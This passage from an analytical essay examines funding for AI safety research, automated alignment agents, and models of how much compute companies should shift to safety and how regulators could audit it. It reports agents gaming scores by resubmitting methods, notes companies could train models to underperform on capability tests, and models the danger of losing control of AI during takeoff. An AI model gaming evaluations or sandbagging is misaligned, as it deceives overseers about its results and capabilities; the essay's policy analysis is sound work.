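Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved safety and preserved the model's general abilities, and someone who had seen those results might have fixed the problem on the next attempt. The agents' best result also came from about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If 150 equally good methods each closed 20 percent of the gap and measurement error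 was typically 3 points, the best would appear to close about 28 percent. Chen and colleagues add that experts at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better than the study's 28 participants.

The agents still cost much less per hour, at about $4 each to run, while the human researchers earned $150. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person working eight hours. This comparison leaves out the cost of the chips used for training and the people who designed the tests.

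### When checking becomes the bottleneck

Cheap agents still need compute to test methods. Training runs for 150 methods, at half an hour each, take 75 hours on one chip. If a fault appeared only after an agent had worked for two days, testing the same number of methods would take at least 7,200 hours. Chen and colleagues expect some harder faults to need such long tests, and warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

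People also have to decide whether the results are right. In a project that takes 100 hours of human work, researchers might spend 80 designing and running experiments and 20 checking the results. If agents could design and run the experiments with almost no human work, the same staff could finish five times as many projects, but would spend all their time checking. Faster agents would not increase that number further, so the next dollar should go to more reviewers or better ways to check.

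The task in this experiment suited automation because tests did much of the checking. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that in research without such tests, agents could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice, even if the agents do not sabotage the work. Developers would then trust an unsafe system. More spending could make this worse by producing flawed research faster than anyone can examine it.

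Cheating is easier to catch when there are fixed tests. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

Automation might also help with checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* suggests using AI agents to test and improve the methods people use to evaluate AI research. This seems promising where researchers can plant known errors and count how many a method finds, but less reassuring for kinds of error nobody has thought to plant.

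### How fast funding should grow

Funding for AI safety could soon rise quickly. Anthropic's seven co-founders plan to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion when the company went public, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. One estimate is that people intend to give an extra $37 billion or more a year from the wealth of leading American AI companies. That covers every cause, including global health and animal welfare, but 1 percent of it would still be more than ten times the Alignment Project's total funding. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, so a lot of money could arrive at once.

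A field can waste a sudden increase in funding if newcomers need supervision. Suppose a field has 100 experienced researchers, each able to supervise one newcomer. In a year, an experienced researcher does 1 unit of useful work, a supervised newcomer does half a unit, and an unsupervised newcomer does a tenth. If the field hires 100 newcomers, it produces 150 units. If it hires 300, it produces only 170, so the last 200 salaries buy 20 units. A year later, the first 100 newcomers would be experienced, and the field could supervise 200 more newcomers and get 100 units from them. Hiring everyone at once makes sense only if work done this year is worth more than five times as much as work done next year.

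Assurance methods might be needed soon if AI is about to advance very fast. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a possible takeoff period that begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. AI that can write all the software for AI research would speed up the development of its successors, so an assurance method that arrived after this period could be too late. But, as Gan notes, companies have less compute and weaker models early in such a period, so each hour of automated safety research would probably achieve less then.

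The money could also disappear if AI companies lose value. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next wave of donations to AI companies' stock-market listings. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years, and suspects that several large safety donors have much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter thought the loss might matter less, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. That is plausible if progress stops, but a company's shares can also collapse while its rivals keep building more capable models.

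A donor can reduce both dangers by promising money for several years and keeping some of it in investments unrelated to AI. Researchers could then hire at a manageable pace without fearing that the grants will stop. If the most dangerous period came sooner than expected, the donor could spend the reserve early, preferably on compute and reviewers for teams that already work well.

### Signs of high and low returns

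Funders can watch for evidence that the next dollar would achieve a lot or very little.

| What to examine | Sign of a high return | Sign of a low return |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that narrowly missed a grant | They stop, while similar funded projects produce methods that developers use | They find other money, or funded projects produce little more |
| Pay and staff | The number of capable researchers rises almost as fast as spending | Pay rises much faster than the number of researchers |
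| Compute | Teams with more chips answer questions they could not answer before | Extra chips stand idle or repeat known results |
| Checking | Independent teams confirm most new results | Unchecked results pile up, or many fail when others repeat them |

A low return on one kind of spending can indicate a high return on another. A funder should pay for people if chips stand idle because nobody has time to design experiments, and for compute if researchers are waiting weeks for chips. The Alignment Project's 41 unfunded finalists would make a good comparison group for the first row, but the comparison could take years because research can take that long to produce a method that developers use. Idle chips and rising pay show up within months, so a donor who receives a large sum next spring will have to rely mainly on those signs.

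## Where extra compute for safety should come from, and whether a required share could be checked

An AI company cannot get much more compute quickly, so it has to take compute for extra safety research from either customers or capability research. Taking it from customers, who use it for applications from programming to medicine, reduces the benefits people get from AI now, while taking it from capability research delays the better models that many of the same customers are waiting for.

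### Proposals to move compute

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed several ways to do this about a week later. One would require each leading company to use, for example, at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, so the extra safety compute would come entirely from capability research. The group would start with a safety minimum of about 5 percent and raise it once the rules worked.

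Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, focuses on how much time safety work gets rather than its share of compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough, and that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that prevention can keep up, though he does not want them to stop training models. He says "an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

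The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that AI companies move resources to safety research only after risk thresholds are crossed. Customers would lose nothing if the danger never appeared. But companies would start the extra safety research late and might not have enough researchers ready to use the compute.

### How safety research lowers risk in Gan's model

Gan's November 2026 working paper on frontier compute compares the two sources by how much danger each removes per unit of service customers lose. The company in his model starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At full speed, the takeoff from automated software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts takes 18 months. Gan sets the danger, that people permanently lose control of AI during those months, at a probability of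 75 percent, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

The danger in any month is

(h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

where h is the danger from having a model of the current capability for another month, k the danger from each step to a more capable model, speed the number of such steps in a month, and S the stock of safety knowledge. Knowledge reduces both kinds of danger in the same proportion, so an increase of 0.69 in S halves all the danger that comes later. If the danger adds up to H over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1.39 gives 75 percent.

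Each month, safety knowledge grows by

0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/5))

where s is the percentage of compute in safety research. Half of the learning at the starting share needs no dedicated compute, because the company also learns from models already in use. The other half has diminishing returns. Raising s from 5 to 14.77 almost triples the safety compute but makes knowledge grow only about 36 percent faster. The difference accumulates, though. If capability advances on the same dates as before, the monthly danger is about 17 percent lower after six months than it would have been, and about 43 percent lower after 18.

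### When customers pay

Gan imagines a regulator who limits how much service customers can lose. The main limit he considers is 11.5 percent of the value they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If capability research keeps its 50 percent of compute, this limit allows a constant safety share of 14.77 percent and leaves customers with 35.2 percent. Customers lose more than a fifth of their compute but only 11.5 percent of its value, because Gan assumes they give up the least valuable uses first. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 58 percent.

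For the same loss of service, the company gains more safety if it uses the compute early. In one schedule, it gives safety 25.8 percent of its compute until it is 30 percent of the way to the final level of capability, and 5 percent after that, which lowers the probability to 52 percent. A 12-stage schedule that starts with more than a third of all compute in safety lowers it to 51 percent. Knowledge gained early protects people for longer, and customers lose less when the compute is used early because the company has fewer chips then and its models are less useful.

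### When capability research should pay too

Taking compute from capability research delays every later model. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the compute devoted to it, while the company's total compute doubles every six months. If x is the percentage of compute in capability research, the period lasts

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83/√(x/50)) months

With x at 50, this period is 18 months. Halving x to 25 lengthens it to about 22 months. The delay is only about four months because the slower company reaches the later stages when it has more chips.

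Slower progress gives safety researchers more time before each new model arrives, but it also exposes people to each dangerous model for longer. Under Gan's main assumptions, the extra research time matters more, so a percentage point of compute taken from capability research removes 25 percent more danger than a point taken from serving customers.

Taking compute from capability research can also hurt customers more, because it delays both better models and the chips that capability research would free up once it reached its goal. If customers could use all of those chips, they would have 95 percent of the company's compute at the end of the period, so they would lose a lot by waiting. If the chips were suitable only for training, customers would go back to 45 percent and would lose much less by waiting. The table compares the sources, with the figures for customers set at 100.

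| Source of one more point for safety | Danger removed | Service lost | Danger removed per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all the freed chips | 125 | 168 | 74 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of them | 125 | 94 | 133 |

Customers and capability research are equally good sources of extra compute for safety if customers would receive 63.5 percent of all compute at the end of the period. If customers would receive more than that, the company should take the next percentage point from them. If they would receive less, the company should also take compute from capability research.

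Several changes in the assumptions reverse the answer.

| Change | Who should provide the next point |
|---|---|
| Capability research starts with more than 64% of compute | Capability research, even if customers can use all the freed chips |
| Capability research starts with less than 42% | Customers, even if they can use none of the freed chips |
| The regulator lets customers lose more than 30.2% of their service | Capability research, even if customers can use all the freed chips |
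| Extra compute loses its value to customers much faster | Capability research, even if customers can use all the freed chips |
| Safety research is less than 13.6% as productive | Customers, even if they can use none of the freed chips |

A large research programme loses little speed when it gives up one point of compute, which explains the first row. The third row arises because customers have little compute left after a large cut, so each further point takes away something they value highly. The length of the period hardly matters.

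Gan cites estimates that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024, above the 64 percent line, and about half in 2025, below it. He concludes that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research, since at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. But that 73 percent includes compute for free users and the company's own use of Claude, so Anthropic's research share could be below 64 percent.

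With the 11.5 percent limit, where the extra compute comes from matters less than the timing. If the company can also cut capability research, the risk under the 12-stage schedule falls by less than one percentage point, whether or not customers can use the freed chips.

### What the percentages rest on

These probabilities follow from Gan's assumptions and are not forecasts. The AI Futures Project offered its 75 percent as an example and described itself as highly uncertain. It also guessed that strict limits on risk could lower the figure to around 40 percent. Gan used that guess to estimate how productive safety research is, by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start would have the same effect. That assumption was his own, and it implies that safety research is fairly productive.

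The comparison between customers and capability research is less sensitive to the starting probability. If full speed carries a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, the 12-stage schedule lowers the risk to 14 percent. If full speed carries a 10 percent risk, the schedule lowers it to about 5 percent. The threshold stays at 63.5 percent in each case because the benefits of both sources shrink proportionally. A reader who thinks 75 percent is far too high can therefore still use the comparison if the other assumptions seem reasonable.

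The model also covers only one company. It represents competition as a rule that no stage may arrive more than 12 months late, so the rival never reacts to what the company does. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and he checked the results himself. Other economists should reproduce the results before a regulator relies on them.

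### Counting compute and classifying it

A regulator who required companies to devote a share of their compute to safety could check the amount of compute more easily than its purpose, as could an auditor of Anthropic's figures. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can see whether a customer's chips are training a model or running one. But they can't tell from this whether a training run is for safety or capability, and many runs serve both.

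Gan estimates how much this ambiguity could raise the risk. In one version of his model, a unit of safety compute also advances capability a fifth as much as a unit of capability research does. Better models then reach customers sooner, which partly makes up for the compute customers lose. A regulator who knew this could require much more safety research within the same limit on lost service, and lower the risk to about 53 percent. A regulator who did not know would have to choose a share that stayed within that limit whether or not the effect existed, and the risk would be about 59 percent. In the model, learning whether safety research has this side effect is more valuable to the regulator than learning whether it is unusually unproductive.

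The side effect would also weaken the AI Futures Project's proposal. The group assumes that putting 25 percent of compute into safety research would advance capability as much as putting another 5 percent into capability research, the same ratio of one fifth. By Gan's formula, cutting capability research from 50 to 5 percent of compute would lengthen the 18 months to about 33. With the side effect, the period would last only about 28 months, so a third of the added delay would disappear even if the company followed the rule exactly.

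### Publication instead of classification

The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the results and code from their required safety research, which would avoid most arguments over what counts as safety research. A company would have little reason to use this compute for capability research, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's researchers, defends openness about research more generally in an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, partly because he thinks it would improve safety research, though he would keep customers' conversations private.

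But a company that must publish its code may keep its best models and methods out of the experiments, so the results would reveal less about the systems people use. The group would therefore allow exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for more exceptions. Publication also shares any capability discovery with every rival, including those in countries without the rule. This is a good reason to begin at 5 percent, which the group considers low enough to be harmless even if companies effectively spent it all on capability.

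A company could instead keep the research private and have auditors estimate how much it would help the company's own models. The regulator could then adjust the minimum. This would protect useful secrets, but it would require the judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

Under either approach, companies could try to get round the rules.

| What auditors would check | How a company could cheat | What the AI Futures Project suggests |
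|---|---|---|
| Compute used for customers | Have an outside firm use it to generate training data, then take the data back | Ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data |
| Compute used for safety | Do capability research and hide the useful results | Give auditors the complete records and make them publish any capability progress |
| Capability of unreleased models | Train models to do badly on the tests | Retrain the models on the tested tasks, and use AI to search the company's research for signs of cheating |

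Auditors would need roughly as much access as a trusted employee, and the group would add harsh penalties and interviews with whistleblowers. Auditors would also have to look for idle chips, since a company could reserve 70 percent of its compute for customers who didn't want that much and leave the rest unused. Anthropic plans its compute as a total rather than by individual workload, so an auditor there might have to start by creating records of what each workload uses.

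The White House accord of September 2026 requires much less. Six AI and chip companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, with internal teams to make the controls work, independent auditors to assess them and a board committee to oversee the results. Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research and doesn't specify who should give it up. A company could keep all of these promises while the share of its compute used for safety fell. Amodei's proposal for permanent outside evaluators would come closer to what a required share needs, because the evaluators would have employee-like access and could check whether a company follows its stated practices.

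### A share without a limit on speed

Taking the extra safety compute from customers does not delay any new level of capability, which is the main reason to doubt that a safety share is enough by itself. In Gan's main case, the best schedule that takes compute only from customers leaves a 51 percent risk. Even if customers gave up far more, 69 percent of their service, the risk would still be 30 percent. Letting the company slow capability research as well would bring the risk down to 21 percent, without delaying any stage by more than three months.

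Even these figures depend on the danger ending once AI outperforms the top experts. In a more pessimistic version of the model, the danger continues after that point and declines only as safety knowledge grows. The risk is almost 100 percent at full speed and over 99 percent with a safety share of 14.5 percent.

Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when a slowdown would help most. Gan's best schedules slow capability research mainly at the start, because an early delay gives safety researchers more time before every later model. The AI Futures Project would rather gain time near the end, when mistakes are more dangerous and much smarter AI could help with safety research. It objects that a constant limit on capability compute gains most of its time at low levels of capability. Gan's main case assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive throughout, which probably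 explains much of the difference. Evidence that better AI makes safety research far more productive would strengthen the case for saving the slowdown until later.

A larger disagreement is about how much time is necessary. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risks depends on people's choices. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes his claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and replies that Anthropic's strategy makes sense only if this is true. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risks very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause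 "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has so far offered much less than a pause or an extra year. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this hopelessly inadequate. Over the six further generations of models he considers, the waits would add up to 84 days, and the real delay would be shorter because researchers could keep using the previous model. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and a "first small step", so it is better evidence of what Anthropic will try than of how far it would go.

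Limits on compute could also fail to slow progress that needs little compute. In an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superhuman AI until 2040, a commenter warned that researchers might discover and publish a method efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Another participant replied that the plan is also meant to slow the discovery of better methods, and a third thought that about 90 percent of such progress depends on large amounts of compute. If that estimate is roughly right, a limit on capability compute would slow most progress, but not all.

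Auditors would still have to classify research under a limit on speed. To enforce Anthropic's 14-day wait, someone would have to decide whether each use of the new model was for capability research. The AI Futures Project's simplest option is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors would not have to classify any research, but companies would also have to stop their own safety experiments.
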